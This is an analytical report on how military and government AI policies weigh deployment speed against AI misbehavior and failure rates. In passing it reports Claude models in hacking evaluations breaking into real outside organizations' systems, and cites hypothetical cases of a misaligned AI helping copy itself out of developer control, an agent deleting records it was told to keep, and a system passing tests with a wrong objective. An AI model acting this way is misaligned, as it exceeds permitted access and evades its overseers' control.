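# How official doctrines weigh the risk of AI misbehavior against the speed of deployment

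## What it means to state an acceptable level of risk

Governments, armed forces and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) publish documents about how much risk they will accept before they hold a system back. Some of these documents set limits, and others set only priorities. The US military's AI strategy, a memorandum of January 9, 2026, sets a priority. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, directs its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment refers to whether an AI system pursues the objectives people intended for it.

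The sentence ranks two risks without giving the size of either. No current AI system is perfectly aligned, so "imperfect" covers both a system that goes wrong once in a million tasks and one that goes wrong every day. Stating an acceptable level of risk would mean specifying how much failure is too much and who would halt deployment if a system exceeded that level.

There is a serious case for putting speed first. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recounts a debate in which one team argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one later. Both teams thought faster development was crucial, but they disagreed about whether rapid acceleration works as a security strategy or leads to escalation. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington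 think tank, calls the urgency of US policy appropriate but argues that alignment will matter more as AI improves. The case for speed doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, though. Someone who fully accepts it still needs to know when a system is too erratic to field, because fielding a sufficiently erratic system would also mean losing the race.

### Misbehavior, misuse and ordinary error

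Misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that its operators did not intend or allow. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three examples, which the company found by reviewing transcripts of tests of its Claude models' hacking ability. In each, a model had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of an outside organization. Anthropic later explained that the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Although people made the first mistake, nobody had asked for or permitted a break-in at a real organization.

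In misuse, a person intends the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers people who tried to use Claude for scams, surveillance and hacking, among other things, between December 2025 and August 2026. A model that carries out a fraudster's instructions is doing what its user wants, so the remedy is to keep the fraudster from using it.

An ordinary error occurs when a system pursues the objective its designers gave it and fails. In 1991, for example, a fault in the timing software of a Patriot missile battery kept it from intercepting an incoming Scud, and 28 American soldiers died at Dhahran. CNAS cites the case as one of the failures that drove decades of investment in testing.

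The line between error and misbehavior is harder to draw than these cases suggest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), draws it according to what the system knows. The paper calls it a mistake when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. If the agent had known and overloaded the line anyway to meet a delivery target, the outage would be the same, but the engineers would face a different problem. More capability usually fixes errors of ignorance, as CNAS points out, but it can make a system with the wrong objective worse. Such a system may also pass its tests, because a wrong objective can produce the right behavior until conditions change.

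The causes of harm can also be hard to separate. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas of risk overlap, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy it out of its developer's control. CNAS adds that a system sabotaged by an enemy may behave much like a misaligned one. The wording of a limit therefore matters, because if it covers only misalignment, somebody has to establish that misalignment caused an event before the event counts, which isn't necessary if the limit covers power cuts from any cause.

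### From risk to a signature

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Multiplying the two gives an average loss, which can mislead. A monthly 1-in-100 chance of losing $10,000 and a monthly 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million both average $100 a month, but a firm with $1 million in the bank could easily absorb the first loss and would be ruined by the second. That is a good reason to keep likelihood and severity separate for as long as possible.

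*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. The decision to deploy should depend on the residual risk, because that is the risk people are exposed to.

The term "residual risk" can mislead if it counts safeguards that are planned but not yet in place. The US military's general safety standard dropped the term in its 2012 edition. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk named after the standard, attributed the change to a policy that someone must accept each risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. The standard now distinguishes the risk at a particular event, such as a test or first use in the field, from the target that a program manager plans to reach. If a manager plans to fit a guard rail to a machine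 next year, someone must still accept the risk of using it without the rail today.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organization says it will accept. NIST describes it as readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives. NIST's framework, which the agency is revising, does not set a level and leaves organizations to define a reasonable tolerance where no established guideline exists.

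An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable in a form that a system can be tested against. An engineer can design to "no more than one injury per million rides", but not to "we take passenger safety very seriously". Some criteria also set how much effort must go into reducing risk. The British rule known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", obliges an operator to keep cutting risk until the cost of further cuts would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Once someone has chosen a criterion, a developer can show that a system meets it by writing a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

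The last element is the risk acceptance authority, the person or body entitled to accept a given level of residual risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard Gill was presenting, makes this role central by defining acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation." Under that definition, a risk becomes acceptable when the right official accepts it, and the definition sets no upper limit on that risk.

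### Six forms a statement can take

Suppose a city lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' bills. The city could express its tolerance for unauthorized payments in any of these ways, all invented:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| A number | The agent may make at most one unauthorized payment per 100,000 bills. |
| A ranked matrix | An unauthorized payment above $1 million that is likely to occur during the agent's service life ranks as High, and the city will not run the agent at High. |
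| A condition that triggers safeguards | If tests show that the agent can change a supplier's bank details unaided, two clerks must approve every payment. |
| A comparison with a baseline | The agent may make no more unauthorized payments than the clerks made last year. |
| A rule about who signs | The treasurer must sign before the agent runs with any High risk. |
| A speed-first clause | Late bills hurt the city more than stray payments do, so departments may skip the trial period. |

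A number is the most exact way to state an acceptable level of risk. US aviation rules set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. But a number needs evidence to support it. Ziosi and colleagues caution that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They add that for some AI dangers, such as loss of human control over a system, there are no relevant past cases to count.

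A matrix is a less demanding way to state an acceptable level of risk. The Department of Defense sorts each possible mishap into one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, and a grid converts the pair into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A mishap is Catastrophic if it causes a death or a loss of $10 million or more. A Catastrophic mishap ranks as Serious if its probability is Remote, and as Medium if its probability is Improbable, which generally means below one in a million. Assessors who have no data may rely on verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible", which two honest people can apply differently. The top severity category also has no upper limit, so a mishap that kills one person and a mishap that kills ten thousand are both rated Catastrophic.

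Leading AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, usually measured in tests, at which stronger protections become mandatory. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk, because it shows that a harm is possible but often leaves out the context, including who might attack and how. In the city's case, knowing that the agent can alter bank details is useful, but it doesn't show how often the agent would do so.

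Judging risk against a baseline is an established practice. European transport regulators, for example, apply the principle that a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers speak of marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond a chosen baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose very different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can climb unnoticed. If ten successive releases each increase risk by 10%, the final one is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, even though each passed a test allowing at most a 10% increase over the previous release.

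Rules about who signs for a risk set how senior that person must be, without limiting how much risk they can accept. Under the US defense policy that Gill described in 2012, a program manager could accept Low and Medium risks, a program executive officer Serious ones, and the acquisition executive of the service or agency High ones. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users, at a comparable level, had to concur first. The policy didn't forbid any level of risk, but it was still a constraint because a senior official who must sign for a High risk has a reason to ask for a better design.

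A speed-first clause ranks the harm of delay above the harm of failure, or lets people waive safeguards to save time. It can be a sensible judgment about present conditions, but to work as a limit it must specify when it stops applying. The city could do this by adding "as long as stray payments stay below ten a month."

### Five questions for any limit

Real documents combine these forms and often blur them. Five questions help to show whether a given text limits anything:

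1. Which event does it limit?
2. How often may that event happen?
3. Per what unit: an hour, a task, a year?
4. Who decides?
5. What follows if events pass the limit?

A bakery with 20 delivery drivers might state its acceptable level of risk in one rule. A driver who causes a second collision in a calendar year must hand the van keys to the manager until he or she passes a driving test. One collision per driver per calendar year is therefore acceptable. Only collisions that the driver caused count, so hail damage does not, and the manager decides who caused each collision.

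Every answer affects the result. If the limit were one collision a year for the whole bakery instead of for each driver, the rule would be 20 times stricter. A limit for each driver gives someone who drives 40,000 miles a year the same allowance as someone who drives 4,000. If drivers judge their own fault, the number of collisions they are recorded as causing will probably fall even if they drive the same way as before. If nobody takes away the keys, the bakery only records collisions and doesn't limit them.

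The unit in which risk is stated needs particular scrutiny for AI, because one model can do an enormous amount of work. An agent that misbehaves only once per million tasks still misbehaves about ten times a day if it does ten million tasks a day. The Department of Defense deals with the same problem in hardware by describing each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for the whole fleet. An "Occasional" mishap is likely to happen at some time in the life of one item, and will happen several times across the fleet.

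The six forms tend to leave different questions open. A number normally specifies the event, the frequency and the unit, but may omit who decides and what follows. A signature rule names the decider and may specify nothing else. Capability thresholds are most specific about what follows and least specific about frequency. A bare speed-first clause specifies none of these five things.

A statement that answers all five questions can still fail in practice if nobody can observe the event. The bakery's manager can count the dents in the vans, while Anthropic found its three break-ins by going back through test transcripts. NIST notes that being unable to measure an AI system's risk does not mean the risk is high or low.

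## What military rules on weapons and autonomy say about acceptable failure

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is unusually precise about what it aims to prevent. It defines "unintended engagements" as attacks on people or things that the weapon's commanders or operators did not mean to attack, but gives no figure for how many are acceptable. The US military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, does have figures, but each program chooses the unit they apply to, and software goes through a separate assessment that produces no failure rate.

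### The event that Directive 3000.09 limits

The directive covers two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) called an engagement unintended if force damaged people or objects that the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 replacement dropped the reference to damage, so a missile fired at an airliner by mistake now counts even if it misses. Both versions also count collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

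Under the directive, a failure can come from a coding error, a confused operator, jamming, a decoy or a situation that nobody foresaw. A wrong attack therefore counts as a failure even if investigators haven't shown that the system was misaligned.

They do have to know what the commander intended, and that can be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks in the area. If it did and hit a vehicle from another unit, people could disagree about whether the attack was unintended.

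### What "minimize" means

Both versions aim to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Taken literally, that aim would be best met by a weapon that never fires. In 2023, the Department of Defense ruled out that reading by adding a sentence to its definition of failure. Minimizing now means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

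The addition makes it clearer than the 2012 wording did that some wrong attacks are tolerable. Engineers have to choose how certain a defensive gun's software must be before the gun fires. A higher threshold reduces hits on friendly aircraft but lets more enemy missiles through. The phrase "acceptable levels" doesn't specify where to set that threshold.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version did not assign this duty. The current directive sets no date for the thresholds, does not require their publication and does not specify whether one threshold should cover all weapons or each program should have its own.

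There are decent reasons not to set a single acceptable failure rate in a policy that covers everything from guided munitions to ship defenses. More mistakes can be justified when a warship has seconds to stop an incoming missile than when a drone is patrolling above a town. According to Just Security, US diplomats gave a similar reason in 2016 for the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", explaining that it was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. A published failure rate might also help an enemy work out how to provoke failures. These are arguments against one public figure for all weapons, but not against requiring each program to write down its own figure, in secret if necessary, before testing begins.

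The directive comes closest to a hard limit in its rules for what a weapon must do when something goes wrong. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the communications link failed, the weapon must not select targets that no operator had chosen. Testers can check compliance with that rule by cutting the link. The 2023 version omits it and distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons by whether anyone intends them to operate autonomously.

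### Testing and senior review

Under either version, a weapon must undergo hardware and software checks, then realistic trials, including some against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is close to AI misbehavior. In 2023, the Department of Defense added two requirements for systems that use AI. Testing must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data. Whoever writes the design requirements therefore sets the pass mark for robustness. The reprogramming requirement is based on the assumption that some faults will surface only in the field and will need fast repair.

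In 2012 the directive required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. Since 2023 it has required them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do. The newer wording is more accurate, because no finite set of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. But the directive doesn't specify a confidence level or an acceptable failure rate, such as 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements.

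After a weapon's first operational trials, the Department of Defense originally required tests of every new or revised operating state, meaning each distinct condition the system can be in. The 2023 text leaves these tests to the discretion of the director of operational test and evaluation. That makes sense for small software changes, but the director could also let a model that is retrained every month go through many changes with little testing. The 2023 text partly compensates by requiring continued monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests.

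Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense assigns the first decision to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Before development, the officials verify seven things, including that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and minimizes failures, and that the planned tests are demanding enough given the harm an unintended engagement could do. Before fielding, they verify that commanders can exercise judgment over the weapon, that a monitoring regime exists, and that a legal review is complete. If they refuse approval, the department may not develop or field the system, according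 to the directive's flow chart.

This gives the officials real power to stop a weapon, but they judge it against a list of qualities, so two panels could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking the rule.

Many weapons don't need the review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.
- So are supervised autonomous defenses that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles.
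- Systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming, are exempt as well.

The exemption for weapons that defend drones was new in 2023. Exempt weapons still need testing. A weapon's category can depend more on how people plan to use it than on what it can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly qualify as autonomous by some measures. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, operators make the final decision to attack.

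The 2023 directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. These require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two concern failure. "Reliable" means that an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested within them throughout its life. "Governable" means that people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. Neither principle specifies when people should turn a system off, so one that misbehaved every week could satisfy both as long as it had been tested and could be turned off.

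### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need." The Department of Defense does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require officials to hold the review later. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver one of several significant loopholes that the update carried over from 2012.

The Department of Defense's 2023 update also widened the waiver. The 2012 text listed three officials who could request one, joined by "and". The 2023 text lists four, joined by "or", so a request from one official is enough. The 2012 waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review, and the 2023 clause contains no such exception. However, the armed services must still conduct a legal review under another paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover. The waiver doesn't cover the testing chapter either.

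A waiver removes the review in which three senior officials must examine the evidence together and can say no, which is narrower than a general permission to skip safeguards. The clause puts speed first, names who decides, and sets no end date.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that its changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He attributed the timing to a rule that directives must be renewed, changed or canceled every ten years. That fairly describes the review process, but the small changes in wording matter more than the unchanged structure to the question of how much failure is acceptable.

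President Trump ordered a further revision, which was due in early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In March, Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest, and in late July Just Security described the new one as pending. No replacement text has come to light since.

### How MIL-STD-882E grades a mishap

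The directive refers designers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety. The standard, whose latest known revision is Change 1 (September 2023), covers mishaps, meaning events that cause unintentional death, injury, damage or loss.

A program first lists hazards and assesses the risk of each. It then looks for ways to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference: designing the hazard out, changing the design to lower the risk, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and finally relying on procedures, training and protective gear. The program checks that the chosen measures work, obtains signed acceptance of the remaining risk, and monitors the hazard for as long as the system is in service.

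The assessment starts with severity. A Catastrophic mishap causes death, permanent total disability, or losses of $10 million or more. A Critical one causes permanent partial disability, hospitalizes at least three people, or costs between $1 million and $10 million. A Marginal one causes at least one lost day of work or between $100,000 and $1 million of damage, and anything smaller is Negligible. Each level also has separate environmental criteria.

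Next comes probability. An appendix offers example figures for the verbal levels, shown here in the full grid:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
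| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings can never earn that rating, however good they are.

A mishap that could kill someone never ranks as Low, so the only way to get it below Medium is to remove the hazard. The Remote row covers a very wide range of probabilities. A fatal mishap with a probability of 1 in 2,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 900,000 both rank as Serious, although the first is 450 times as likely.

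The level determines how senior an official must sign, and no cell in the grid forbids use.

The standard's appendix explains that a program can count mishaps per missile firing, flight hour, mile driven, year or lifetime of an item. That flexibility is necessary for a standard that covers both trucks and torpedoes, but the choice of unit can change the resulting risk assessment.

### Why software takes a different route

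The standard acknowledges that the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate and can't be derived from historical data. Engineers can measure how quickly metal parts wear out, but a software fault is in the program from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it, so past running time may reveal little about the next mission.

It therefore replaces probability with a measure of how much the software can do before something else can intervene. The top category, Autonomous, covers software that controls dangerous hardware with no chance of intervention. Semi-Autonomous software leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. The next two categories cover software with redundant protections and software that only influences an operator's decisions. The last covers software that has no bearing on safety.

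The category and the severity of the worst mishap together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets how much work the developers must do. At index 1, they must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 3, they don't have to analyze the design or code. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing specific to safety. Under the standard, developers who skip the required work must record the software's contribution to risk as High at index 1 and Medium at index 3.

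Requiring teams to complete set tasks is a sensible response to missing data, but it measures effort. A team can complete every task and still not know whether its software fails once in 1,000 uses or once in a million. Failure rates are even harder to judge for AI, because code analysis works best when people wrote the rules in the code. A neural network's behavior comes mostly from numerical weights set during training, which an inspector can't read line by line as they would code.

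### A targeting aid in the matrix

Suppose an AI program scans drone video and marks vehicles that look like missile launchers. An operator examines each mark and decides whether to strike. The hazard is that the program marks a civilian truck and the operator approves the strike, killing the people inside, an outcome that would be classed as Catastrophic.

Suppose trials show that one in 500 vehicles marked as targets is civilian, and that operators catch nine out of ten of those errors. One mark in 5,000 then leads to a wrongful strike. Counted per mark, the probability is Remote and the risk is Serious, so a program executive officer can accept it.

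The same aid might produce 10,000 marks during its service life. At one wrongful strike per 5,000 marks, the expected number is two, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. The probability is therefore Frequent and the risk High when counted over the aid's lifetime. The decision to accept the risk moves up to the acquisition executive, even though the software and operators are the same. To count as Remote over the aid's lifetime, the aid and its operator together would have to make a fatal error less than about once in 10 million marks.

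The risk rating depends as much on the operator as on the software. If tired or hurried operators caught only half of the errors, the rate would rise to one wrongful strike per 1,000 marks. That rate is classed as Occasional, which makes the risk High even when counted per mark. A trial with alert operators could therefore produce a rating that doesn't hold in combat.

The software route has a similar weak point. An aid that only informs the operator falls in the influence category, which gives it index 3 for a Catastrophic mishap. But if operators have four seconds per mark and approve nearly everything, a strict assessor could argue that the aid is Semi-Autonomous in practice. That would move it to the stricter index 1 and require analysis of its design and code.

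Directive 3000.09 might not require senior officials to review the aid, whether it is part of a weapon or separate software. As part of a weapon, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the Department of Defense includes in that category weapons that cue potential targets to an operator who decides whether to engage them. It would then need testing but no senior review. As separate software that sends suggestions to headquarters, it might fall outside the directive, since the 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

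### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It makes named people responsible for AI risks and requires defense organizations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. It also applies the rule that risks be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

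ALARP requires the risk owner to be able to explain why a further reduction in risk wasn't worth making. MIL-STD-882E requires an official to sign for a Serious risk, but the American matrix doesn't require that explanation. Under ALARP, if a better set of test images would halve the targeting aid's errors for £200,000, the owner has to buy it unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

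The rule also treats delay as a burden, so a commander can argue that six more months of trials would be excessive. But it favors safety, because the owner may stop testing only when the burden greatly exceeds the benefit, whereas a speed-first clause favors earlier deployment.

The ALARP rule requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", but by itself it sets no maximum. If nobody knows how to make a dangerous system safer at a reasonable cost, the system can meet the rule and still be very risky. Regulators therefore commonly pair ALARP with an upper limit on risk, but JSP 936 sets no general limit on how often military AI may misbehave.

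NATO's texts are more abstract. The alliance adopted six principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in October 2021, and kept them when it revised the strategy in 2024. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. The two that concern failure, reliability and governability, closely follow the American principles of 2020. Under them, AI should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 30 countries can agree on wording like this because each member decides how much testing is enough.

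China's public statements come mostly from its diplomats. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged governments to keep weapons under human control. A working paper it submitted to United Nations talks in July 2022 divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war.

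This paper is the only one of the texts that declares a class of weapon unacceptable outright. If a weapon must have all five features to belong to that class, the class is very small, and adding a working stop button would be enough to exclude a weapon from it. The paper classifies weapons by type, not performance, so it doesn't address how often an acceptable weapon may hit the wrong target. The People's Liberation Army has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that would show who approves such weapons, or on what evidence.

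### The five questions applied

| Text | Which event? | How often? | Per what unit? | Who decides? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Unintended engagement | "Acceptable levels" | Not given | Three senior officials, or the deputy secretary by waiver | Without approval or a waiver, no development or fielding |
| MIL-STD-882E | Mishap, by severity | Ranked levels with example figures | Chosen by the program | An official matched to the risk level | A more senior signature |
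| US AI principles (2020) | Unintended behavior | Not given | Not given | Not given | People must be able to deactivate the system |
| JSP 936 | Harm from military AI | As low as reasonably practicable | Not given | Named risk owners | Further reduction until the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| NATO principles | Unintended behavior | Not given | Not given | Each member | People must be able to deactivate the system |
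| China's 2022 paper | Use of a weapon with five features | Never | Not applicable | Not given | A proposed ban |

Numbers missing from public documents may still exist. Individual weapons programs may have reliability requirements, completed risk matrices and signed risk acceptances that outsiders never see, possibly including the thresholds that Directive 3000.09 calls for. Secrecy can protect a weapon's weak points, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a program has set a strict limit or none at all.

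Outside critics have mostly pressed for better safeguards rather than a stated limit on the failure rate. In June 2026, US Senator Gallego, who worried that a hasty update of the directive would weaken testing, sent the defense secretary six questions on topics including friendly fire, enemy manipulation, harm to civilians and briefings for allies (Gallego, 2026). None was about what rate of unintended engagements the department considers acceptable.

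## How US national security policy of 2026 ranks speed against imperfect AI

US policy on AI in national security changed twice in 2026. In January, the Pentagon's AI strategy ranked delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. In June, President Trump replaced a 2024 policy that barred agencies from using high-impact AI that failed realistic tests. His new memorandum calls for both rapid adoption and reliable systems. None of these documents gives an acceptable failure rate, but they differ in who can hold a system back and on what grounds.

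### The rules of 2024

In the White House's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), President Biden also warned that the United States risked losing ground to competitors unless the government acted with "responsible speed". The memorandum's definition of AI safety covered harm from "unintended behavior", and Biden ordered a separate framework to set rules for agencies.

That document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited nine kinds of use. For example, agencies could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It classed other uses as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, among other things, safety, civil liberties or national security. Directive 3000.09 still governed weapons, but the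 high-impact definition was broad enough to include separate targeting software that the directive may not cover.

Agencies had to follow 12 minimum practices before using high-impact AI, and two of these could rule out its use. One required agencies to compare a system's expected benefits with its potential risks, and not to use it if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks". The other required them to test the system in a realistic context, and not to use it unless the tests confirmed that it would work as intended with its risks sufficiently reduced. Agencies also had to document, as far as practicable, how they would measure and limit the system's errors.

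Weighing risks against benefits let agencies accept more risk for an urgent mission than for sorting mail. This is sensible, but an official who hoped for large benefits from a system could justify almost any risk.

Suppose a military command wanted software to estimate how many civilians were inside a building before an air strike. The framework prohibited that use unless the command had tested the software rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. No waiver could remove this condition, because waivers applied only to the minimum practices, not the prohibitions. But the framework did not define "rigorous", so two testers could disagree about whether software that missed one civilian in ten was good enough.

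An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a specific system for up to a year at a time. The officer first had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The president's national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days, and departments had to publish the total number every year.

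Agencies had 180 days to begin following the practices. That period ended in April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, so his administration had to apply a framework written under Biden.

### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

The Department of War strategy of January 9, 2026 is a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and tells leaders to treat cycle times and adoption rates as decisive. In the next sentence, he ranks delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. "Alignment" appears nowhere else in the memorandum, and Hegseth does not define it.

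If Hegseth meant the word in its usual technical sense, the sentence asks leaders to accept some misbehavior.

"Alignment" could also mean agreement between offices. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" to mean that one policy is consistent with another, and the sentences around this one are about how fast the department works. On this reading, Hegseth is telling leaders not to wait for every office's plans to fit together, and the sentence isn't about AI misbehavior.

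It could also refer to a model's values, since Hegseth later objects to ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Or it could mean the fit between a commercial model and a military job. For example, a unit might start using a general chatbot for logistics before anyone had adapted it, and accept the ordinary errors that result.

The technical reading is the most natural one in a document about deploying AI, but the choice has practical consequences. If a program manager learned that an AI agent sometimes deletes records it was told to keep, the manager could cite the sentence under the technical reading as a reason to field the agent anyway, whereas the sentence would be irrelevant under the reading about offices.

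The sentence also applies the same ranking of risks to very different systems, whether an error would mean a bad meeting summary or a bad target recommendation. Hegseth launches seven "pace-setting projects", which range from agents for office work to agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Hegseth writes "I direct" when he assigns tasks, but he words his ranking of these risks as "we must accept," not as an order. He then orders the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI efforts, to measure how quickly the seven projects deploy.

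### Thirty days, blockers and lawful use

Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. His order requires a schedule with vendors that "enables" deployment in that time, but not deployment itself, so a commander could hold back a troubling model without violating the order. But the order also makes the 30-day schedule a "primary procurement criterion", which gives vendors and buyers a strong reason to meet it.

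The schedule could put heavy pressure on testers. By May 2026, eight companies had agreements to put their AI on the department's classified networks. If each released four major models a year, testers would get a new one about every 11 days. If a full evaluation took 90 days, each model would enter service with two-thirds of its evaluation unfinished.

The strategy also mentions testing where Hegseth tells leaders to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, test and evaluation, certification and hiring. This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, for example by buying more test equipment, or it could mean treating testing itself as an obstacle. The end of the list favors the second meaning, because it refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and "other" implies that the earlier items inhibit fielding too.

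Hegseth counts risk tradeoffs among the "subjective questions" that leaders must approach as if the country were at war. Deciding how much risk to accept does require judgment, but a system's failure rate is a matter of fact that testers can often measure.

A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those Congress has not written into law. Directive 3000.09 and the safety standard MIL-STD-882E are department documents, so under a literal reading the board could waive parts of both. But under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive its senior review, and the strategy leaves unclear which rule would prevail.

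Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. The same official sets up the board that can waive requirements of that kind.

The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, by July 8, 2026. Hegseth says the department needs models without vendor rules that could limit lawful military work. An elected government has a fair claim to decide such matters rather than leave them to a supplier. But a vendor may prohibit a use because its model is too unreliable for it, and the clause removes those prohibitions too. The law still requires care in attacks, but it doesn't specify how often a model may be wrong. The clause became central to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

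### What the department measures

Hegseth asks for several measurements:

- how quickly the seven projects deploy, reported monthly
- how long their operational cycles take, also reported monthly
- how much people use AI systems
- how much those systems affect missions
- how objective the models are.

The strategy bases future funding mainly on use and mission impact. It does not require counting wrong outputs, unauthorized actions or emergency shutdowns. It mentions failure once, as something that "accelerates learning and improvement".

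If staff use one tool to summarize intelligence reports 10,000 times a day, and one summary in 200 contains a serious error, the tool produces 50 serious errors a day. If they use a second tool 2,000 times a day, and one summary in 5,000 contains a serious error, it produces about two every five days, but the first tool scores five times as high on use.

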